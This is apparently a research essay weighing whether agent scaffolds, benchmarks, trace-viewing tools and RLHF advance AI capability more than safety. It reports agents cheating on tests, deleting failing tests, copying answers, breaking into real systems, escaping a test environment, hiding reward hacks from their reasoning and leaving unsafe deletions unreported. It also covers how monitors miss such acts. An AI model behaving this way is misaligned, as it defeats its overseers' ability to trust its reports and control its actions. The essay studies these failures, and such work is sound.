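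Better models also limit how long a scaffold's advantage can last. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that from 2023 to 2025 the computing needed to train a model to a given level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold each year. At those rates, a new model trained with the same amount of computing as the old one could match a scaffold's tenfold compute-equivalent gain on its own after about seven to ten months. At the older estimate of threefold a year, this would take about two years. This limit applies only if the newer model no longer benefits much from the scaffold, which seems roughly true of the strongest coding models.

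Competitors may take longer to discover methods that laboratories keep to themselves. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as wanting to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes its competitors have not yet discovered everything it knows. An outside researcher who published an equivalent method could give it to all of them sooner.

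Tools that coordinate large numbers of agents might belong to this group. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that once AI can do research, progress will depend partly on how many agents can work at the same time without repeating one another's work. Better coordination tools would raise that number, so their effect could be much larger than a test of one agent on one bug would suggest.

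An ordinary coding scaffold released today probably adds at most a few points to the best models' benchmark scores, and something equivalent would probably have arrived within weeks. A new way to coordinate a thousand research agents deserves more caution.

### Benchmarks as training targets

A benchmark speeds up capability gains only if developers use it to improve their next models. They can train on a coding benchmark with automatic tests almost as it is. The model attempts a task, the tests check whether it succeeded, and training reinforces what worked.

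SWE-bench shows how easily a benchmark's format can be reused for training. According to Dan and colleagues, it established a common format for coding benchmarks. An agent works on a real project inside a container (an isolated copy of the software it needs), and hidden tests grade the result. Other researchers then built training environments in the same format. One of these, SWE-smith, produces training tasks in large numbers and shares several authors with SWE-bench and SWE-agent.

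*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), an essay by an AI researcher, attributes most recent improvement in models to better training data. By better data, it largely means data that resembles the tasks developers care about and the tests others will use to judge their models. The essay relies on experience in the field, not on measurements. But developers have an incentive to train on data that resembles the tests, since they report SWE-Bench Pro scores when they release models and customers use those scores to choose between models.

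Scores have also risen fast. SWE-agent solved 12.5% of the full SWE-bench in 2024, and leading models now solve over 90% of the Verified version. On the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4%. Developers training towards the benchmarks could explain this, but so could models getting better at programming.

Part of an increase in a benchmark score can come from something other than a gain in capability. Before Dan and colleagues cut off internet access, one leading model copied reference solutions word for word from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. Models may also have memorised solutions during training, which blocking the internet cannot prevent. A benchmark that developers can beat in these ways misleads the public about AI's abilities but does less to improve them.

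Repairing a benchmark therefore makes its scores more trustworthy and its tasks more useful for training. Dan and colleagues fixed or removed 480 of 731 tasks, many because the tests required something that wasn't in the instructions. A developer who used the repaired tasks for training would reward fewer wrong answers and punish fewer right ones.

Companies that sell coding agents can write private tests and learn from their customers' failures, so they would know that bug-fixing matters without a public benchmark. Other teams can also produce similar work quickly. While Dan and colleagues were repairing SWE-Bench Pro, another team published its own repair. The first benchmark in a new format probably has a much larger effect on capability than the tenth, and a benchmark for a skill that companies have neglected may have the largest effect of all. If that skill is dangerous, the size of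 the effect is a reason to keep the tasks private.

### Tooling beside other sources of progress

Most of the improvement in coding agents since 2024 seems to have come from the models. With only a command line, GPT-4 Turbo fixed 11% of the bugs in a subset of SWE-bench. With little more than a command line, Opus 5.5 fixed 93% of those in a subset of SWE-bench Verified. The subsets differ, but no scaffold has added close to 80 points to a model's score. Liu and Han also cite a broader benchmark on which scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the same model, and by 16.8 points across twelve models in the same scaffold.

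*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, responds to a proposal from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Pachocki had proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on a measure called pretraining loss. A laboratory would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its AI well enough.

Kaplan's data include Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. This loss is measured before the model is put in a scaffold, so its steady fall shows progress that did not come directly from scaffolds. A limit on AI development based only on loss would therefore not count whatever scaffolds and later training add.

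Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. He said people often overestimate this figure. If so, they probably also underestimate how much of the models' ability comes from better methods and data.

Tools can still contribute indirectly to progress in the models themselves. Developers can train a new model on traces from agents run in a good scaffold, and the new model then has some of the skill without the scaffold. Engineers and researchers also use coding agents to build the next model. A comparison that holds the model fixed does not measure either effect.

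This makes it hard to say which projects are too small to matter. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest limiting the computing that companies use for capability work and treating work that uses very little as negligible. This rule would be convenient for a regulator, and the scaffold comparisons of 2026 mostly support it. But Davidson and colleagues found techniques that use little computing and match a fivefold increase in training, so low computing use doesn't prove that a project's effect is small.

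### Evidence that would settle the size of the effect

How much capability a tool adds is fairly easy to measure. A tester could run several current models with the new tool, with the best existing tool and with a minimal loop, and repeat each run. Liu and Han calculate that several hundred tasks are enough to detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. The tasks should be hard enough that the best models still fail many of them, and the tester should compare scores at equal cost. In some tasks, a person should check in on the agent, since that is how people use the products.

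Researchers could estimate how much open tools bring capability forward by examining past ones. They could choose, say, 30 features that first appeared in open-source scaffolds and ask companies when their own engineers started building the same features. If most started before the open version was published, the open tools brought little forward. If most started soon afterwards and credited the open tools, the tools mattered. Researchers should choose the features before learning when companies started, because famous cases are likely to be the influential ones and would skew the sample. Companies' internal records would be far more reliable than memories, but outsiders would need permission to see them.

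Benchmarks need a different test. Before publishing a benchmark, its designers could randomly hold back half the tasks and also prepare a set of tasks that test a neighbouring skill. If later models improve faster on the published half than on the hidden half, developers have probably trained on the published tasks or on leaked solutions. If models improve faster on both halves than on the neighbouring skill, the benchmark may have led developers to work on the skill itself. Twenty benchmarks could settle this, but a single one could not, because companies might have become interested in that skill for other reasons.

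The hardest part is finding out how much a better tool speeds up AI research as a whole. AP (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that figure doesn't separate the effect of tools from that of better models or more computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much of the company's research is done by AI and how the company divides its computing power. Those numbers would help, but they wouldn't isolate the effect of tools either.

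Trammell suggests a more direct experiment that gives groups of agents of increasing size the same research problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and measures how much each group achieves in a fixed time. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how many more agents can usefully work together, and the increase in their results would estimate how much the tools add to capability research.

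## Whether observing agents makes them safer or mainly better

The argument for favouring safety is stronger for observability tools than for scaffolds, because people can't correct misbehaviour they haven't noticed. But engineers also use these tools to make agents more capable. Whether safety or capability gains more depends largely on what people look for in the traces and what they do when they find it.

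### From a recorded run to a finding

Suppose a laboratory runs an agent on 1,000 bugs like the login fault and wants to know how often the agent tampered with the tests. The harness first saves the trace of each run to a log. Inspect, an open-source testing framework built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), saves a log like this for every test. An observability tool then indexes the logs so that a researcher can find, for example, every successful run by one model.

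Reading the traces of 1,000 runs would take a person weeks, so a language model does most of the reading. In Docent, a tool from the nonprofit lab Transluce, the researcher types a question such as "did the agent change or delete a test?" The model searches the traces, returns passages that seem relevant and sorts them into groups. The researcher then reads the passages and decides which cases are real.

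Suppose the model flags 60 runs and the researcher confirms tampering in 45. The model may have missed other cases, so the researcher can also read a random 100 of the 940 runs it did not flag. If two of them involve tampering, the model probably missed about 19 cases and found only about 70% of the total. This estimate is rough because it rests on only two cases, but without the sample the researcher couldn't estimate how many the model missed.

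Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, generates transcripts as well as grading them. One model simulates the users and tools that the tested model interacts with and tries to draw out bad behaviour. Another model grades the transcripts, and people read the worst ones. Researchers can use Petri to study situations that rarely arise in ordinary work.

### What people have found in traces

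Kapoor and colleagues used Docent to read their agents' logs and found that some agents had searched the website Hugging Face for the benchmark instead of solving the task, while others had used the wrong credit card to book flights. When Anthropic ran Petri on 14 leading models, some of them tried to report a fictional company for plainly harmless acts, such as releasing clean water into the sea.

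Asking a model how it would behave is a poor substitute for observing what it does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a typical questionnaire describes a dilemma in a few sentences and offers a choice of answers. A working agent has to piece together the same facts from emails, chats and files, and it can act on them.

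Asking agents about their behaviour afterwards doesn't work well either. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that AISI ran five models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. The models broke the rules to reach the goal in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs. When AISI later asked them about it, they called the behaviour wrong less than half the time.

Searching transcripts can uncover incidents, but it can also miss them. In the largest search so far, in July 2026, Anthropic looked through about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. Someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake, though Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search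 missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff noticed them in August while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. That is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure how often such a search misses incidents.

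METR had less success investigating the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment. METR (2026) had more than a thousand extremely long transcripts to examine and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The data also lacked a small part of the agents' activity and communication. A better trace viewer would have helped METR examine the transcripts, but it could not have shown the unrecorded activity.

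### One trace, two uses

In one of the 45 runs in which the agent tampered with a test, it opened the login file, saw only the first 100 lines, made two changes to the wrong function and then deleted the failing test. A safety researcher who reads this trace records the deletion, protects the test files and checks whether the agent does the same elsewhere.

An engineer reading the same trace is more interested in the steps before the deletion. The file viewer had cut off the function that checks passwords, so the agent never saw the fault. The engineer makes the viewer show more lines, and on the next run the agent repairs the login page properly. The agent is now better at its job and has one less occasion to cheat, but it may be just as ready to cheat the next time it gets stuck.

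In February 2026, LangChain, which sells a trace viewer alongside its toolkit, described using traces to improve an agent's performance. It had agents read the traces of failed runs, group the errors and suggest changes to its coding scaffold. With the same model throughout, the scaffold's score on a benchmark of command-line tasks rose from 52.8% to 66.5%. This gain is relative to LangChain's own starting point, so it shows little about how the scaffold compared with the best one then available. The procedure is almost the same as searching traces for tampering, except for the initial question.

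The US standards agency NIST has documented a safety use of observing agents. It built a tool that reviews transcripts for agents cheating on benchmarks, had people check each case of successful cheating the tool found, and improved the tool as it went. Even this work has a commercial use, because a developer who finds that an agent copied its answers learns which tasks it cannot yet solve and what to train next.

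Companies therefore already want to fix cheating, but they have less reason to study the failures of more powerful systems. Using Petri to study false reports of wrongdoing comes closer to examining those neglected failures, and the transcripts would do little to raise a coding score. The more a tool is designed around such questions, the stronger the case that it favours safety.

Agents can read one another's records too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, which could see what their teammates had submitted. Sharing work lets agents build on each other's progress, but it also spread cheating. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated as well. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still did. When agents share a record, a monitor that spots a cheat after other agents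 have read it may be too late to stop them from copying it.

### How much cheating goes unseen

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. It includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one of these scenarios, in which a user asked an agent to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

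| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The estimates are imprecise enough that models with similar rates could easily swap ranks. For Claude Opus 5.5, the plausible range is 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private tests to AI developers.

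The difference between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 suggests that a company can reduce cheating between releases. Whether observability tools contributed is unknown. A fall in the measured rate can also have another cause, because

measured cheating = actual cheating × share detected.

If an agent cheats in 10% of runs and testers detect 90% of the cases, they measure a cheating rate of 9%. If they measure 1% for the next version, it may cheat in about 1.1% of runs, with testers still detecting 90% of the cases, or it may still cheat in 10% of runs, with testers now detecting only 10% of them. Readers can't tell which from the published rate alone.

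Audits of the same benchmark can find very different rates of cheating. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 traces. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5% of the tasks, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they passed only 26.1% of the tasks without cheating. NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of its logs from the benchmark.

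Those two percentages aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of passes and the other a share of all logs. The cheated passes in Kouremetis's audit come to about 15% of all runs, which is still about fifty times NIST's figure. NIST used older data collected for other purposes, and warned that its tool might have missed cases. Differences between the models and the set-ups could explain much of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that NIST overlooked 98% of the cheating.

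Kouremetis also tried to stop the cheating. The tendency to cheat fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under strict instructions that listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. But four models cheated more under some of the instructions, and some of the remaining cheating took a different form, which could be seen only in the traces.

A more dependable approach is to plant known opportunities to cheat in the tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with a leading benchmark of command-line work, so that software can detect when an agent takes one. Testers do not need human or AI judges for those opportunities, and they can use the known cases to measure how many a trace-reading tool misses. Other cheats remain harder to count.

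### Readable steps or training end to end

The value of a trace also depends on whether the agent's written reasoning is closely connected to its actions. Christiano assumed it would be when he argued for agents, but Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disputed this in 2023.

Christiano thought AI was heading towards systems that imitate the steps of human thinking and combine them into impressive results. It seemed to him that almost all of models' ability to reason in writing came from copying human reasoning. He offered to bet that the gaps between a model's instant answers, its answers after written reasoning, and its answers with tools would grow. He expected that training agents end to end, by rewarding the result of a whole task, would make only a marginal difference.

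Habryka expected such training to make a big difference. He thought it was the fastest route to capable agents and among the worst for safety, because it gives a model no reason to work in steps that people can follow. As far as he could tell, dividing a task among several calls to a model had hardly ever beaten a good prompt. Another reader offered a counterexample, Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well only because of its scaffold. Habryka agreed that it was a good counterexample, but he predicted that written reasoning would become less faithful as models improved, and that models would do more of the work internally.

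Habryka was right about the training he feared. Since late 2024, the leading developers have built reasoning models by rewarding correct results on difficult tasks, and the strongest coding models now need little more than a command line. Christiano was right that written reasoning and tools would become more important to performance. Today's agents still write down much of their thinking, so the dispute depends on how informative that writing is.

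*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at the cases where a model used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Anthropic also trained models in settings with a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

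The hints in these tests were easy to use without any thought, so the results support Habryka less clearly than they seem to. METR later made the hints complicated enough that a model had to work through them to benefit, and the written reasoning then nearly always showed that the model had used them. This result is the more relevant one for dangerous actions that require long planning, but it is less reassuring about bad habits that require none. When METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its main disagreement was that the model could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning without the tests making this obvious.

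In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor reading a coding agent's reasoning caught 95% of its cheating, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only its actions. When they trained a model with a penalty for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but largely stopped mentioning it. So developers can make written reasoning useless for monitoring by using it as a training signal, even when they mean well.

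In December 2025, OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly" monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reward-based training at the scale then in use had not made monitoring materially harder. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one and be easier to monitor, though it cost more to run. Choosing the smaller model would be close to Christiano's original preference for small models that do more of their work visibly.

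On this evidence, Habryka was right about the method but has so far been too pessimistic about the result. However, the tested models are several releases old, and the pattern may not hold. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, an essay from early 2026, says that perhaps the best news in AI safety is that models show little sign of scheming or colluding, since this lets people use models to monitor other models. It warns that if this changed, even measuring alignment would become hard.

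Outside monitoring also depends on access. Codex users get only a short summary of the model's reasoning, as Bolin's account of the encrypted text made clear. An outside group can improve the monitoring of commands and outputs by building a better trace viewer, but the company decides who may read the full reasoning.

### When limited ability is the main protection

In 2026, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, then makes claims about their alignment and about safeguards such as monitoring.

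In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

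The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR had given a similar reason a year earlier, when it cited Opus 4's limited abilities as part of its case for thinking sabotage unlikely.

That protection weakens as models improve. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but said Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

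A simple formula shows what this means for agent tooling. Let a be the chance that an agent attempts something seriously harmful, s the chance that it has the skill to succeed, and m the chance that monitoring fails to stop it in time. The risk is then

a × s × m.

If a tool doubles s, then m, the share of attempts that monitoring misses, has to halve to keep the risk the same. For example, an m of 40% would have to fall to 20%. If better models and tools together raised s from 2% to 50%, m would have to fall from 40% to 1.6%. These numbers are invented, and treating s and m as independent is optimistic, because a more skilful agent may also be harder to catch.

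A tool that raises capability therefore reduces the protection METR relied on, unless observation improves enough to replace it. For an ordinary coding scaffold the loss is probably small, since companies would soon have built something similar. An observability tool might easily offset the loss, since reducing m from 40% to 30% would make up for a one-third increase in s. But m falls only if somebody uses the tool to stop harmful actions, while s may rise whenever an engineer uses it to improve an agent. If a company installs a trace viewer only for debugging, its agents become more capable but its monitoring doesn't improve.

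### A trial with planted faults

Published rates of cheating don't show what an observability tool contributed, so they can't settle whether it favours safety. A laboratory could find out by training an agent with, say, 20 known faults, some that lower its scores and some that make it untrustworthy without lowering them. It would give half of its teams the new tool and the other half an ordinary log viewer. After a month, it would count how many faults of each kind the teams had found and repaired, and test each team's version of the agent on new tasks.

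Suppose teams with the tool cut the share of harmful actions they miss from 40% to 20%, and their agents become 5% more likely to succeed at difficult tasks. If the agents' success at harmful tasks rises by the same proportion, the risk falls by nearly half, since 0.5 × 1.05 is about 0.53. If the share missed falls only to 36% while success rises by 20%, the risk grows by 8%, since 0.9 × 1.2 is 1.08. The teams should not know which faults to expect, and the tool's designers should not help choose them. Otherwise, the trial would mostly measure how well the tool finds the faults its designers had in mind.

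The makers of these tools could provide evidence now, at lower cost than a trial, by publishing what share of searches concern misbehaviour and what share concern failed tasks, without naming customers. A search for deleted tests could serve either purpose, so the makers would also need to ask a sample of users what they changed as a result. If nearly all the changes were meant to raise scores, it would be hard to maintain that the tool mainly helps safety. The trial would need repeating as models change, because a single new training method could remove much of the value of a tool that relies on written reasoning.

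## How training on human feedback went from safety research to product

Safety researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to make AI systems do what people want. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Christiano had worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, and early in 2023 he and Habryka argued about whether that research had mainly helped companies sell AI sooner.

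### From simulated robots to language models

People can often recognise good behaviour without being able to define it. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, therefore showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which they preferred. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the choices by giving each clip a score. If the two scores are a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

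e^a / (e^a + e^b).

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) described a way to train a simulated robot using people's choices between pairs of short video clips of its behavior. A model learned from these choices to score the robot's behavior. If one clip scores one point higher than the other, the model gives it a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that to 88%. The robot then trained to earn high scores, and it learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. The paper linked this work to the concern that AI systems may pursue objectives that differ from people's values.

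Christiano saw RLHF as a first step. He expected it to fail when people could not judge the consequences of an action, or when an AI behaved well only until it could get away with behaving badly. But most researchers he had talked to thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so few were interested in fixing those failures. He wanted to show that the basic method worked.

An early attempt with language models in 2017 looked too weak to pursue, and OpenAI completed its first such project two years later. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones, but not to the article's first three sentences copied verbatim. The models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) wrote better summaries of Reddit posts than either humans or much larger models without RLHF. Some of the team then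 began applying the method to OpenAI's products.

### InstructGPT and ChatGPT

GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, so it might respond to a question by writing more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned it into InstructGPT, which tries to do what the user asks. They used three steps:

1. Contractors write good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learns to imitate them. This is supervised training.
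2. The model writes between four and nine answers to each of a new set of prompts. Contractors rank the answers, and a reward model learns to predict the rankings.
3. The model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm called PPO adjusts the model to score higher. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from the supervised model, because it might otherwise learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

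The whole process used less than 2% as much computing as GPT-3's original training. About 40 contractors supplied the training data and most of the ratings. In the main test, they compared the models' answers to prompts from customers whose data was not in the training set. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They also preferred a small version of InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 with more than 100 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

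Supervised training alone produced part of this improvement. When Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with a model of the same size that had gone through only the supervised step, contractors preferred InstructGPT 73.4% of the time.

OpenAI (2022) trained ChatGPT with the same methods, adding conversations in which trainers played both the user and the assistant. The company started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, and offered the result free in a chat window. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

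### From $10 billion to a few days

Habryka thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capability about as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's value. He credited RLHF with most of that effect.

When Christiano called the figure unreasonable, Habryka explained how it could be right. He guessed that AI investment in 2023 would be $200–500 billion, that it could easily vary by half from year to year, and that new products caused about half of this variation. New products would then account for $50–125 billion, and ChatGPT would need to account for only 8–20% of that. After seeing the UBS estimate, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half.

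Christiano had been thinking of a narrower kind of investment. Measured against Habryka's totals, $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%, a figure Christiano was probably happy to accept. But he thought an increase of that size would bring powerful AI forward by only one or two weeks, and by less than a week if it lasted a single year. As a rough check, if progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more for one year would save 7 to 18 days, but extra money usually brings diminishing returns, so the real saving would be smaller.

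Habryka thought the money ChatGPT attracted was three to five times as harmful as other AI investment, because more of it went directly towards building general AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

| Who guessed | What the guess covers | How much sooner powerful AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 2–5% more investment in AI | 1–2 weeks |
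| Christiano | ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | ChatGPT's release | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

Christiano based the last guess on having sped up AI by "a few tenths of a percent" during those years. For example, 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

Estimating RLHF's effect from the guesses about ChatGPT's release also requires estimating RLHF's share of the impact, because OpenAI could have released some kind of chatbot without it. Habryka attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, and half of 12 weeks, the middle of his range, is six weeks. Christiano thought ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect with supervised training on good conversations. If RLHF's share was a tenth (an invented figure), the middle of Christiano's range gives less than two days. The size of ChatGPT's effect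 and RLHF's share of it contribute about equally to the 24-fold difference between the two results.

### Why ChatGPT succeeded

Christiano gave more weight to the chat window, the free access and the training for conversation. He also thought the public had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, and would have found out by the time GPT-4 appeared.

Two earlier OpenAI models provide a partial test. According to OpenAI, as reported in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate human-written answers, as well as model answers that people had given the top rating. Its successor, text-davinci-003, came out two days before ChatGPT and was trained using RLHF with a reward model.

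Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, tested the RLHF model and the supervised one on nine kinds of language task. The RLHF model did about as well as the supervised one on most tasks and worse on two. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, likewise said the RLHF model got higher ratings from people "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model it started from, according to The Decoder's *GPT-3.5*.

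Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* found a larger difference when the prompt contained no examples. The RLHF model was then over 30% more accurate than the earlier model at labelling restaurant and shop reviews as positive, negative or neutral. With four labelled examples in the prompt, it was slightly worse, at 87.2% against 91.6%. The RLHF model was also much better at writing rhyming verse. Scale AI had supplied the human feedback for it, so the company had an interest in a good result.

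Scale AI's test without examples is closer to how most people use a chatbot, so its result supports Habryka's view that RLHF made the models easier to sell. But the comparison measures only part of the effect of human feedback, because OpenAI had already trained text-davinci-002 on answers that people rated highly. OpenAI may also have changed the training data between the two models.

The difference was not obvious to everyone. A writer on the forum LessWrong complains in *OpenAI lied about SFT vs. RLHF* that for about ten months of 2022 outsiders believed text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model. But a participant in the 2023 discussion who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better on the day it came out. ChatGPT had the advantage of being trained on conversations, and Christiano would have kept that training in his supervised alternative.

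The worst things a chatbot writes may matter more to a company than its average quality. Techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024), a copy of an article from The Verge, reports that Facebook had withdrawn its Galactica bot shortly before ChatGPT's release because it produced false research. Habryka thought RLHF made it much easier to prevent such embarrassments. He pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved aggressively towards users in February 2023. One commenter guessed that it had received only supervised training. Christiano thought it more likely that Microsoft had trained it badly, because it repeated itself in ways that better models with only supervised training did not.

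OpenAI gave a reason to expect RLHF to reduce false statements in particular. A supervised model learns to copy what a human trainer would write, which may draw on facts the model has not learned. The model can therefore learn to state facts confidently whether or not it has the information to support them.

Later experience also partly supports Christiano. RLHF Book's *Lecture 2*, from a course on training language models, describes countless specialised models built with supervised training alone. But developers can now train such models to imitate the answers of stronger ones, which was much harder in 2022.

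RLHF probably explains less than half of the initial excitement, since the chat window and the improved underlying model were also new to most users. It may have mattered more to OpenAI's ability to keep the product online. A direct test would give two groups of users the same chat window and versions of the same underlying model, one trained with RLHF and the other with supervised training on the same conversations. It would compare how many users came back and how often each version produced something that would have made a company withdraw it.

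### When others would have built it

Christiano was always sure that somebody would eventually have used RLHF anyway. The basic idea already existed in 2017, and his paper cites a long line of research on learning from human ratings and rankings. Its main contribution was to make the method work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

Christiano expected that John Schulman's team at OpenAI would have done the same or something equally good. Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT and wrote the PPO paper, according to Patel's introduction to an interview with him. Habryka did not find this example convincing, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if persuaded that it would speed up AI. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to build useful things.

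Anthropic described its own RLHF assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), seven months before ChatGPT appeared. But former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, so Habryka did not count it as independent. He asked for examples from organisations with no connection to Christiano and received none.

Habryka also noted that GPT-3 had been available for a long time without anyone producing a ChatGPT. But GPT-3.5, a considerably better model, was less than a year old when ChatGPT came out. According to Techyes, OpenAI's team regarded chatbots as a backwater, and some wanted to wait for GPT-4. That model came out in March 2023, so waiting would have delayed ChatGPT by about three and a half months. This is some evidence about the effect of the release, but little evidence about how long OpenAI would have taken to develop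 RLHF without the earlier research.

Before ChatGPT, some of Habryka's opponents had told him that their work on RLHF was valuable because it might not happen otherwise, so they could not later excuse its commercial effects by saying that somebody else would have done it. Christiano answered that the work started before RLHF mattered commercially and would otherwise have happened later, once it did. If companies would have developed RLHF on their own by early 2023, the early work gave safety researchers the method more than five years sooner, but gave it to customers only a few months sooner. The safety benefit can therefore come from a much longer head start than the commercial harm does, although nobody knows whether that happened in this case.

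### What safety researchers gained

RLHF made the models of the time somewhat safer. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks that should be answered only from the supplied text, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked it to be respectful. But it was no less biased, and it was more toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for toxicity. Ouyang and colleagues thought its greatest limitation was that it usually followed instructions even when that could cause harm.

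The gains for more powerful systems are less clear. Several proposals for aligning them build on RLHF, including debate, in which AIs argue opposing sides and a person judges. Christiano had hoped to test such ideas on small models soon after RLHF worked, but they turned out to need models roughly 100 times as large. He conceded that researchers could therefore have worked on something else while others developed RLHF, and he considered this the best argument that his work had achieved little.

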